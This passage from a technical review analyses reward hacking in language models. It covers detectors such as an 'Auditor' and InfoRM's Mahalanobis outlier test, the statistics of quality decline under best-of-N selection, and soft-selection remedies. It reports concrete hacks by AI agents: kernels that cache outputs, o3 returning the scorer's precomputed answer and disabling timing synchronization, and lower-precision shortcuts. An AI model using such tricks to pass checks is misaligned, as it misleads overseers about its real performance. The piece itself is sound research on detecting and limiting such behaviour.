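The hacked examples come from a policy called the Hacker, which reinforcement learning trains to score highly while evading the Auditor. Some of its high-scoring responses may be good, so Beigi and colleagues select those with a high value of

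S = (1 − C) × G

where G is the response's lead over the preferred response, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the preferred response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, a Hacker response that scores 3 has a G of 1. With an alignment of 0.2, its S is 0.8, and with an alignment of 0.9, its S is only 0.1. This rule favors responses with low alignment, so a plot of the selected examples would show separation even if alignment had nothing to do with hacking.

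Beigi and colleagues ran several controls for this risk. They trained versions of the Auditor on hacked examples chosen in other ways, and built a second test set that reversed the usual pattern, so that genuine responses had low alignment and hacked ones had high alignment.

| Detector | AUC, standard test | AUC, reversed test |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment alone, no Auditor | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Auditor, examples chosen by alignment | 0.70 | 0.57 |
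| Auditor, examples chosen by excess score | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Auditor, examples checked by task measures | 0.80 | not reported |
| Auditor, full selection rule | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Alignment alone is a weak detector of hacked responses, which is hard to reconcile with the clear separation in the plot. The plotted responses may have been easier cases. The Auditor does much better and still works on the reversed test, so it must use other information in the representation. The version with task-checked examples is the most convincing, because its labels do not depend on the preference direction and it still reached 0.80.

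These results suggest that hacked and genuine responses can be separated in the representation, though with a fair number of errors. They do not show that hacked responses form a cluster there, because the Auditor was trained on labels. Its training also included a loss that pulls responses with the same label together in its own internal representation and pushes the two labels apart, so training would partly cause any gap there. Without that loss, the average AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.76.

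Beigi and colleagues also report lower error rates than these AUCs would suggest. For sycophancy, the Auditor misclassified 6.8% of one group and 8.6% of the other. Any detector that accurate has an AUC of at least 0.85, but the Auditor's AUC for sycophancy was 0.82, so the two results must come from different sets of responses. The error rates probably come from the easier set.

### A growing share of hacked outputs

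In the same experiments, the share of the policy's outputs with high scores but low alignment rose during training to 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length bias and 42% for code gaming. Beigi and colleagues conclude that hacking emerges as a drifting subpopulation rather than as a uniform change across all outputs. If so, a two-component mixture would describe the outputs well.

But the percentages alone do not show that hacked outputs form a separate group. Suppose outputs are normally distributed and 2% lie beyond some boundary at the start of training. If every output then moved by about 1.9 standard deviations, 42% would lie beyond the boundary, but there would still be only one group. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the outputs that did not cross the boundary stayed where they were. This kind of shift cannot happen in best-of-N sampling, because the policy is fixed.

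### Scores that are too good to be true

A score can reveal a hack when honest performance has a known limit. Several examples come from GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. AI agents now often write and optimize these kernels, usually with the goal of producing the correct output as fast as possible.

In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents sometimes reported speedups of more than 1,000 times on one kernel. The kernel could pass the correctness checks by storing its output after the first run and returning the stored copy on later runs instead of recomputing it. METR describes a similar case from 2025, in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its program appeared almost infinitely fast because it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and because it disabled the synchronization needed to measure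 run time properly.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, turn this kind of warning sign into a rule. For each of 235 kernel problems, they estimate the shortest run time that the hardware allows:

minimum time = max(operations ÷ peak computing speed, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

For one problem, the limit is 0.06 milliseconds. They inspect any kernel that appears to beat its limit, checking for both reward hacking and errors in the limit. The limit can be wrong because it is estimated only from the size of the data. If the data contain many repeated values, for example, a genuine program may be able to skip some of the work.

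Many hacks stay within the physically possible range. Lin and colleagues' other checks, which included monitoring the running program and having a language model review the code, flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common hack, with 259 cases, was computing with less precise numbers than the problem required, which saves time without necessarily breaking any physical limit. Only 67 submissions reused stored outputs. A hack could also be much faster than the typical kernel and still look like an excellent genuine one, since the median agent-written kernel left about 37% of the original gap to the hardware limit unclosed.

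METR had mixed results when it looked for hacks by inspecting unusually high-scoring runs. In a set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this method found three hacks and a language-model monitor found four, including two of the same ones. Both methods raised many false alarms. When METR read every o3 run in three groups of tasks where high scores had exposed hacking, it found far more cases, because many attempts to hack had failed and so had not produced high scores.

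The method does not work when an honest solution can earn the maximum score, as in programming tasks scored only on whether the tests pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training with an incomplete set of tests, where 8.82% of the rewarded programs failed a stricter set. An audit confirmed that 48% of these failures were wrong programs (95% confidence interval 36% to 61%), while the others had causes such as faulty tests or timeouts. Roughly 4% of all rewarded programs were therefore wrong but received the same score as the correct ones.

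## How can a rare group of hacked responses win the selection?

Best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring candidate, so a very rare kind of response that outscores everything else will win more often as N grows. It can lower the average quality of the output even when most candidate pools don't contain it. But average quality can fall the same way without a separate group, so a decline is weak evidence of a cluster.

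### A one-in-a-thousand hack

Suppose 0.1% of a policy's responses to a prompt are hacked, and these outscore all the others. A hacked response then wins whenever the pool of N candidates contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. This is about 3% at N = 32 and 40% at N = 512.

A pool of 512 responses contains an average of about 0.5 hacked responses. About 60% of such pools contain none, 31% contain one, and about 1 in 500 contain four or more. A cluster needs several members close together, so no clustering algorithm could find this group in one prompt's pool. An outlier test might still flag a lone hacked response. Combining the pools of 1,000 prompts would give about 512 hacked responses, which could form a cluster if hacks for different prompts resemble one another.

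### Average quality as a function of N

The effect on quality depends on how good responses are at each rank. Let u be a response's score quantile, so that u = 0.9 means it outscores 90% of the policy's responses to that prompt. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at that quantile. A random candidate is equally likely to have any quantile, so all N candidates fall below u with probability u^N. The winner's quantile therefore has density N u^(N−1), and the average true reward under best-of-N is

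V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) builds its analysis on this identity, which assumes independent candidates and no tied scores. As N grows, best-of-N quickly comes to depend on the very top of the ranking. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of responses 47% of the time.

To apply it to the example, suppose a hacked response has a true reward of 0 and every other response has a true reward equal to its quantile. Then V(N) = N/(N + 1) × 0.999^(N+1). The last column of the table shows what would happen if the top 0.1% were as good as their scores suggest.

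| N | Hacked responses in the pool, on average | Chance that one wins | Average true reward | Same, without hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.8% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 12% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 512 | 0.51 | 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 2.05 | 87% | 0.13 | 1.00 |

This reward model would rank 99.8% of random pairs correctly, since only 0.2% of pairs include a hacked response. It would score nearly perfectly on an ordinary accuracy test.

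The identity depends only on the order of the scores. Every number in the table would be the same if the hacked responses led by ten points instead of a hundredth of a point. We therefore cannot infer from a decline in quality whether there is a gap in reward score between hacked responses and the rest.

### When quality can fall

A second identity gives the effect of adding one more candidate:

V(N + 1) − V(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

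The new candidate changes the selection only if it outscores the current best one. The change in true reward is then the difference in Q between their quantiles. The weight u^N (1 − u) is the probability that the old best lies below u and the new candidate above it. This weight is never negative, so V can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere. The weight is largest at u = N/(N + 1), which is the 99th percentile when N is 99, so at large N, Q has to fall near the top for V to fall.

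Gui and colleagues also proved that V has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V does the same or falls from the start. In that case, it is safe to stop at the first N where another candidate no longer helps.

Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Other patterns are possible, although they say these four are the only ones for any bounded true reward. Suppose responses are wrong in the bottom half of the scores, right from the 50th to the 90th percentile, wrong from there to the 99.99th, and right above that. By the identity, accuracy rises from 40% at N = 1 to 60% at N = 3, falls to 1% at N = 100, and rises to nearly 100% at N = 100,000. The theorem requires Q to change direction at most once, which is plausible for many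 prompts but not guaranteed.

For the common case of a rise and then a fall, Khalaf and colleagues call the best setting the hacking threshold. For best-of-N, it is the N at which the slope of V is zero:

∫₀¹ Q(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

In the 0.1% example, the threshold is about 31 candidates. Each extra candidate adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a hack, and beyond the threshold the ordinary responses improve too little to make up for it. Solving the equation requires an estimate of Q, so someone must measure the true reward of a sample of responses.

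### Defects that small pools cannot reveal

Suppose two reward models have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of scores. Gui and colleagues show that their average true rewards under best-of-N can differ by at most

(highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) × (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate comes from the top δ, which is at most Nδ. A defect in the top 0.1% can lower the reward by at most 3% of its range at N = 32, but by up to 63% at N = 1,000. In general, a defect has almost no visible effect until N is around 1/δ.

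So testing up to some N can't rule out a decline at a larger N. Even if 10,000 responses to a prompt include no hacked ones, the hacked share could still be as high as 0.03% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that share, if hacked responses outscored all others, one would win 14% of selections at N = 512.

### Declines without a separate group

Researchers measured such declines before they had this explanation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected responses with the smaller models. As N grew, the large model's score for the selected response rose and then fell, following

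d (α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d² is the KL divergence between best-of-N and the original policy, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to N = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that random noise cannot explain the decline if the noise is normally distributed and independent of quality. If the true reward is also normally distributed, its average rises in a straight line with the score. They attributed the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a bias towards length may become a problem only once answers are longer than those in that data. This explanation doesn't require a separate group either, since answers can get longer gradually.

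Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the result for noise depends on its tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. They considered responses that score above a threshold, with errors independent of quality. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of these responses falls back to the policy's overall average if the errors have heavy enough tails. The average instead grows without bound if the tails are light enough and quality has no upper limit.

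Gui and colleagues extend this to best-of-N with a bounded true reward. A very high score can come from a good response with a large error or a poor response with a slightly larger one. Which is more likely depends on how much rarer the slightly larger error is. Suppose half of all answers are correct, the true reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and the score is the true reward plus an error with density p. The odds that an answer with score s is correct are then p(s − 1)/p(s). The table shows the resulting probability when the error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a Laplace (two-sided exponential) distribution with scale 1, or a Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but heavy-tailed.

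| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% | 51% |

With normal errors, adding candidates always improves accuracy, but by smaller and smaller amounts. With Laplace errors, accuracy levels off at 73%. With these heavy-tailed errors, accuracy peaks at N = 11 and then falls back towards 50%, the accuracy of picking at random.

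In the heavy-tailed case, every answer's error comes from the same distribution, and the scores of all the answers together have a single peak. The wrong answers that win are the ones with the largest errors, not a separate group. A better reward model delays the decline in true reward but doesn't prevent it. In simulations with even heavier tails, Gui and colleagues raised the correlation between score and true reward from 0.5 to 0.95, which moved the peak in true reward from N = 12 to N = 32.

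Even normal errors can cause a decline if wrong answers have more variable scores. Yano and colleagues estimate that the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) answers, and σ_w is the larger of the two. For the GSM8K scores described earlier (averages of 0.42 and −0.86, standard deviations of 0.61 and 1.14), N* is about 18. This is only a rough guide, because the approximation is poor for small N and the figures are averages over many problems.

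These figures also give a realistic version of the 0.1% example. Suppose half the answers are correct, and the scores of correct and wrong answers are each normally distributed. An answer that scores 0.9 then has an 82% chance of being correct, compared with 60% at a score of 2 and 7% at 3. Only about 0.1% of answers score above 2.5, and 83% of those are wrong, so selecting from them is as risky as selecting from a group of hacks. But they are not a separate group. The two sets of scores overlap so much that they form a single peak, and the top 0.1% is the end of a wide distribution.

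A decline in quality therefore shows that the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than some that score lower, but not whether they are a different kind of response. The absence of a decline doesn't rule out a cluster either. Hacked responses could form a tight group around the 95th percentile of scores, and if the responses above them were genuine, best-of-N would select those genuine responses instead at large N.

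### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that its errors have light tails. However, the errors may not be independent of quality, and 16,000 texts would probably not include a kind of hack that occurs once in 100,000.

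Gui and colleagues directly measured accuracy at the top of the ranking, using public data with correctness labels. The data cover 13 reward models and five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, multiple-choice questions, instruction-following and short Python programs. For each prompt, one of four policies generated 32 responses. For each of the 65 pairs of reward model and task, the researchers compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average accuracy for the prompt.

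The top four were less accurate than average in only six pairings, all on the programming task. Only one of the six, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, showed a statistically clear rise and then fall in accuracy. Its accuracy peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at N = 32. Three others were most accurate at N = 1 and lost between 8 and 17 points by N = 32.

These failures look more like generally poor ranking than a rare group of hacks at the top. In four of the six pairings, the reward model ranked a correct program above a wrong one less than half the time. Rare hacks may still exist in the other two pairings, since 32 responses per prompt are too few to learn much about a defect in the top 0.1%.

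The wrong programs among the top four were also not degenerate. Compared with other wrong programs, they were typically about 13% longer and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to include a description of the function. They were 13 percentage points more likely to have explanatory text outside the code and 13 points less likely to include examples or assertions. These small differences suggest a shift in style, though the researchers did not test for clusters.

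Gui and colleagues then tested whether their measure could predict when a smaller N would help. For each pairing, they chose a limit on N using half the prompts and tested it on the other half. The limit clearly helped in 9 of 130 tests. The accuracy of the top four relative to the average predicted these cases with an AUC of 0.983. This AUC measures how well the statistic identifies pairings where a limit helps, not how well it detects individual hacked responses. Ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well (AUC 0.972), and the difference was not statistically significant.

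The spread of the top scores can be computed without labels, but its AUC was 0.355, worse than guessing. The same set of scores can belong to excellent programs or to wrong ones. In the 0.1% example, the score distribution would be the same if the top 0.1% were the best responses.

In a separate experiment, changing the reward model's input was enough to make accuracy decline. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. When four reward models scored each answer along with its question, accuracy did not clearly decline with any of them up to N = 256. When they scored the answer alone, accuracy with one, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at N = 4 and then fell by 6 percentage points. The clear decline disappeared when the researchers restored the usual chat format with a placeholder for the question, so the unusual format was probably part of the cause.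 The candidates were the same throughout, so any clusters in their text were present with and without the decline.

### Selecting less aggressively

Limiting N is one way to avoid a decline. Another is soft best-of-N, which picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score. At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to win, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

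Soft selection can work well against rare hacks, but only if their lead in the scores is small. If the hacked responses in the 0.1% example led by a wide margin, soft selection on the raw scores would nearly always return one whenever the pool contained one. Replacing scores with quantiles removes the margin. With λ = 32, the average true reward at N = 512 would then be about 0.94 instead of 0.60, because dozens of other candidates have almost the same quantile as the hacked response and it would usually lose to one of them.

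Khalaf and colleagues use quantiles in this way, and choose λ using a set of responses whose true rewards they know. In one experiment, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy reward misleading only for the highest-scoring few percent. When this defect affected the top 5%, soft best-of-N gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around N = 50 onward. The defect began at an arbitrary point in a continuous range of scores, so this decline also did not require a distinct kind of response.

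Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to choose the level of caution without labels. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, take the K highest (about the square root of N), and compute

κ = average over the top K of ln[(1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − rᵢ)]

where r_(K+1) is the next score down. A large κ means that many candidates crowd close to the maximum. The method then weights candidates more evenly, and when κ is small it behaves more like soft best-of-N. Hsu and colleagues call the crowded case heavy-tailed, but this describes the scores near their upper limit, not extreme errors of the kind that Kwa and colleagues studied.

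In tests with up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, ordinary best-of-N often declined, while Best-of-Tails largely avoided the decline and was more accurate than a method that was always cautious. This suggests that the shape of the scores can be useful in some settings. The poor result for score spread doesn't contradict this finding, because Gui and colleagues used a different statistic and could not run Best-of-Tails on their data. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that κ is noisy below about 50 candidates and that scores with several peaks can distort it. The method might therefore be least reliable when hacked responses form their own peak.

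### The same problem in robot control

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The model proposed up to 75 short movement sequences at a time. A physics simulator predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the simulator, such as random noise in the predicted positions of objects or an arm that responded too strongly to commands.

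Across all 60 test cases, increasing the number of candidates (N) from 1 to 75 with a flawed simulator raised the rate of safe task completion slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, it reached 49.8%. For some groups of tasks, the rate fell at large N. In one group that involved safety around people, it fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, but the pattern persisted when they ran more trials. The predicted reward also fell over this range, so this isn't a clear case of the proxy rising while true quality falls.

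A more direct test used a rule that rejected every candidate the simulator predicted would violate safety. With noisy object positions, the rule still chose an unsafe movement in 95 decisions at N = 5 and 161 at N = 75, because the simulator wrongly predicted that those movements were safe. The noise affected all candidates in the same way, so the increase does not require a special group of hacked movements.

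At N = 75, soft best-of-N with the best settings raised safe completion by about 4 percentage points when the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly, and by about 1 point when positions were noisy.

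## Are hacked responses outliers in the reward model's internal representation?

Hacked responses often seem to be outliers in the internal representation of a reward model called InfoRM. In plots for four language models, they lie far from ordinary responses, which is the strongest published evidence for this pattern. But the evidence mainly covers conspicuous hacks such as repetition and needless refusals, and the pattern did not reliably appear in a standard reward model's representation. The hacked responses also came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning, whereas best-of-N sampling uses policies without that training.

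*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first reported the link between outliers and hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to more language models and introduced a new outlier test.

### How InfoRM compresses a response

A standard reward model computes its score from a vector of several thousand numbers, which may encode topic, wording, length and much else. InfoRM squeezes this information into a shorter latent vector, typically of 128 numbers, and training penalizes it for keeping more than it needs. This technique is called an information bottleneck. If X is the text, Y the annotators' choice and S the latent vector, the goal is to maximize

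I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term is larger when the latent vector helps predict the annotators' choice. The second is larger when the vector contains other details of the text, and β sets how much those details cost. Neither term is practical to compute exactly, so Miao and colleagues maximize an approximation (a lower bound) instead:

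1. A language model reads the prompt and response, and an added layer turns its encoding into 128 means and 128 standard deviations.
2. InfoRM draws each latent number from a normal distribution with the corresponding mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. A small neural network converts the latent vector into a reward.
4. Training minimizes the usual Bradley-Terry penalty plus β times the KL divergence between these normal distributions and a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

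The KL divergence for one latent number is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has zero divergence, but it is pure noise. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 encodes something precise about the response and has a divergence of 3.8, which adds 0.38 to the loss after multiplying by a typical β of 0.1. For comparison, the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.69 when the model gives both responses the same score. Encoding a detail this precisely is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the predictions considerably.

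The bottleneck removes information that doesn't help predict annotators' choices, which may not be the same as information irrelevant to quality. If annotators favored long answers, for example, length would help predict their choices, so InfoRM might still encode it. But policies trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, so the bottleneck seems to reduce length bias.

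### Two measures of outliers

The 2024 paper used a measure called the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). It applies DBSCAN to the latent vectors of the trained policy's responses and finds the center of each cluster. It then takes the Euclidean (straight-line) distance from each center to the nearest response by the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model:

CSI = sum over clusters of (number of responses × distance)

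If 900 responses form a cluster 0.1 away and 100 form one 5 away, the CSI is 900 × 0.1 + 100 × 5 = 590. When Miao and colleagues trained a policy with a standard reward model, the policy's CSI on one dataset jumped between steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high.

This measure looks for clusters without using labels, but the total does not show whether hacked responses form their own cluster. The total would also rise if all the responses formed a single cluster that moved away from the SFT responses. The published pseudocode also seems to treat all the isolated points that DBSCAN marks as noise as one cluster, whose center may not be near any of them.

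The 2025 paper instead uses the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which is the share of responses that fail a statistical test:

1. InfoRM computes latent vectors for responses from the SFT model and the trained policy.
2. The SFT vectors provide the reference mean and covariance.
3. Each of the trained policy's responses gets a squared Mahalanobis distance from this reference.
4. The chi-squared distribution converts the distance into a p-value, the chance that an ordinary response would be at least as far away.
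5. The test flags responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01, and MOP is the share it flags.

With 128 numbers per response, the squared distance averages 128 for ordinary responses, and the 1% cut-off is about 168. The test has an even chance of flagging a response only if the response is shifted by more than six standard deviations in total. Any group of responses the test reliably flags is therefore very far from the reference.

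### Results on four language models

Miao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They trained reward models on two public Anthropic datasets, which compare answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained the fine-tuned models on prompts from the same datasets with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and used GPT-4 to label the hacked responses.

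They plotted the results for 15 datasets, which include everyday instructions, unsafe requests, common-sense problems and questions with false premises. For every model and dataset, they report that hacked responses had much larger Mahalanobis distances than the trained policies' normal responses, which stayed close to the SFT responses.

The normal responses are a useful control, because they would have moved too if training had moved everything the policy wrote. But the 60 combinations of model and dataset are not independent tests, because all the training prompts came from two datasets. The other datasets mainly show that the pattern holds when the trained policies answer different kinds of questions, and they add little evidence about what would happen with different training.

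Policies trained with a standard reward model had low MOP early in training, but it rose sharply later. GPT-4's preference for those policies over the SFT model declined late in training, which suggests the rise in MOP coincided with a real loss of quality. Policies trained with InfoRM had lower MOP throughout, but they still showed some signs of hacking on prompts about harmful topics.

### A sharp rise in MOP can come from gradual change

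MOP can rise sharply even without a separate group of hacked responses. Suppose the latent vectors have 128 dimensions and follow a normal distribution, and training gradually increases their spread by the same proportion in every direction. The table shows the share of responses that the test would flag at the 1% level.

| Increase in standard deviation | Share flagged (MOP) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
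| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 75% |

The share rises quickly because ordinary responses in 128 dimensions all lie at a similar distance from the center, about 11.3 give or take 0.7, and the cut-off is about 13. A small change in the whole distribution therefore pushes many responses past the cut-off. The distance plots are better evidence for a separate group, because they show that the responses GPT-4 labeled normal stayed near the reference.

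MOP can still be a useful warning sign during training. Miao and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B with a standard reward model. GPT-4 rated the resulting policy above both one trained to the end and one trained with a KL penalty. Early stopping only requires that the average response get worse as MOP rises, which would not be enough for filtering single responses.

### Penalizing distance during training

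Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a training penalty, called IBL (information bottleneck latent regularization). The policy maximizes

average of [proxy reward − γ × Mahalanobis distance]

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how GPT-4 compared Llama2-7B trained with InfoRM and IBL against four alternatives, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless test prompts.

| Alternative | Helpful: win / tie / lose | Harmless: win / tie / lose |
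|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 60% / 29% / 11% | 66% / 28% / 6% |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66% / 24% / 10% | 43% / 41% / 16% |
| InfoRM alone | 28% / 48% / 24% | 39% / 45% / 16% |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57% / 30% / 13% | 30% / 46% / 24% |

The large gains over the standard reward model come mostly from InfoRM itself. Adding IBL clearly helped on harmless prompts but helped only slightly on helpful ones. The paper argues that IBL gives the policy more freedom than a KL penalty because it constrains a summary of the response instead of the probability of each token. The results on helpful prompts fit this explanation.

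These win rates show that the penalty is useful, but it could work even if hacked responses didn't form a separate group, because any penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point can limit gradual drift. Low MOP under IBL is weak evidence that hacking has stopped, since training directly reduces the distance MOP uses. The win rates are more informative because they come from GPT-4's judgement of the text.

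The theoretical argument for IBL also concerns uncertainty more than hacking. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a finite set of comparisons leaves uncertainty about the weights. Miao and colleagues show that the lowest plausible reward for a response is then its estimated reward minus a multiple of a Mahalanobis distance. The penalty is therefore largest for responses whose rewards are most uncertain, and these could include unusually good ones. The proof also assumes that annotators compared responses similar to the SFT model's and that the reward is linear in the features, whereas InfoRM computes the reward with a small neural network.

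### What GPT-4 counted as hacked

GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. In one example, a policy correctly described the best soil for cacti, then wished the user luck and continued with advice on moving succulents outdoors and pruning them.

GPT-4 labeled each response using only the prompt and the response itself. Its labels did not depend on the latent vectors, so the separation in the plots is not circular in the way some of Beigi and colleagues' results were.

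The criteria's main weakness is that they omit both the proxy reward and factual accuracy. In the earlier train example, GPT-4 would probably label candidate E, which repeats one sentence forty times, as hacked. Candidate C might count as normal despite its flattery and confidently wrong answer. The "normal" responses near the SFT model's responses could therefore include plausible-sounding hacks, and the plots cannot show whether such hacks are outliers. A rambling response may also count as hacked even if the reward model gave it a low score.

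The 2024 paper could have tested this more directly. In its simulations, a 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement, so every response had both a proxy reward and a true reward. Miao and colleagues used these scores to show that InfoRM reduces reward hacking, but they based their outlier analysis on GPT-4's labels. They could have checked whether the outliers had high proxy rewards and low true rewards.

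GPT-4 also labelled only the trained policies' responses. SFT models can ramble and refuse harmless requests too, but the plots do not show where such SFT responses lie. If they were also far from the center, the distance would reflect a type of text that training had made more common, whereas if they were close to it, training must have produced a new type of text.

### The choice of distance

Miao and colleagues compared three measures of distance on Llama2-7B with AlpacaFarm, a dataset of everyday instructions. Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from the others. The groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between vectors, was near zero for nearly all responses.

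They had good reason to choose Mahalanobis distance, because it accounts for how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. Suppose SFT responses have a standard deviation of 10 on one latent number and 0.1 on another, and hacked responses are higher by 1 on the second. Variation in the first number would hide this shift in the Euclidean distance, but the Mahalanobis distance would count it as ten standard deviations. Hacked responses probably differ from ordinary ones mainly in directions where ordinary ones vary little.

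If so, a standard clustering algorithm applied to the raw vectors could easily miss them. This seems to conflict with the success of CSI, which uses DBSCAN and Euclidean distance. CSI may succeed anyway because it measures the distance to the nearest SFT response instead of to the average of all SFT responses.

Directions with little variation can also cause false alarms. InfoRM's bottleneck tends to leave some latent dimensions unused, so their means are almost the same for every response. If the test used those means without the random noise, even a trivial change in them could produce a large distance.

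In the terms used here, Miao and colleagues' plot of Mahalanobis distances is evidence that hacked responses are outliers, and perhaps that they form a second mode in the distance. Miao and colleagues describe these responses as forming a "distinct cluster" under this distance, but the plot cannot show that they form a cluster in the latent space, because it shows only how far each response is from the center. Two responses could both be 30 away in opposite directions, and so be very different from each other.

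### The choice of representation

Miao and colleagues also compared InfoRM with a standard reward model. In the standard model's latent space, the responses were more spread out and many outliers were not hacked responses. They conclude that the outlier pattern is unique to InfoRM's latent space and that MOP and IBL work only there.

This comparison relies on t-SNE plots, which can hide outliers and exaggerate clusters. Mahalanobis distances in the standard model's representation would be a better test. Beigi and colleagues' results suggest that hacked responses may be separable in that representation even if they are not outliers.

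Many of these experiments trained the policy with the standard reward model and used InfoRM only to analyze the policy's responses afterwards. The hacks that appeared as outliers in InfoRM had therefore exploited a different model. This may help detection, since a second model may not share the first one's errors. But it also means developers cannot assume that hacks of their own reward model will appear as outliers in that model's representations.

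The cause of the difference is uncertain. Miao and colleagues attribute it to the bottleneck, which removes irrelevant details and leaves a compact space where unusual responses stand out. They cite earlier research that used information bottlenecks to detect anomalies. But the 2024 paper found that hacked responses were still outliers when β was only 0.0001. At that setting, the penalty for keeping information was almost zero (less than 0.0004 for the precise latent number described earlier).

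The shorter vector might therefore matter more than the penalty. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, a shift of three standard deviations gave an outlier test an AUC of 0.56. With 128 features, the same shift would give an AUC of about 0.65. Testing a standard reward model with an added 128-number layer and no information penalty would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Mapping and filtering the data

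Two further steps in the MOP calculation could affect the results. The first is a "locality-preserving mapping", which transforms the latent vectors and is meant to keep similar responses close together. Miao and colleagues say that it preserves local differences and makes hacked responses easier to detect as outliers.

Mahalanobis distances don't change under any reversible linear transformation, such as rotating or stretching the space. A mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more must therefore be nonlinear or discard some information. Either kind of mapping could be reasonable, but it might create some of the separation itself. Researchers could check this by choosing the mapping on one set of responses and calculating MOP on another, with and without the mapping. The problem may be limited to MOP, because Miao and colleagues say their distance plots use the original latent space.

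The second step filters the vectors, keeping only those within a high-probability region, to bring the reference data closer to the normal distribution that the test assumes and to prevent a few extreme SFT responses from distorting the covariance. But the filter may also remove unusual responses that the SFT model does produce. If 3% of its answers were needless refusals far from the center, the filter could drop them, and the test would then flag similar refusals from the trained policy as unlike the SFT model's answers.

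MOP was low early in training, when the policies were still similar to the SFT models. This suggests that the mapping and filter did not cause many false alarms on ordinary responses. Measuring how often the test flags new SFT responses would be a more precise check, and the rate should be about 1%.

### Evidence on individual responses

To judge the test as a detector, we would need to know what share of hacked responses it flags and what share of normal ones it flags by mistake. Miao and colleagues show the separation mainly through plots and don't report these error rates. The closest available figure comes from another paper with the same lead author.

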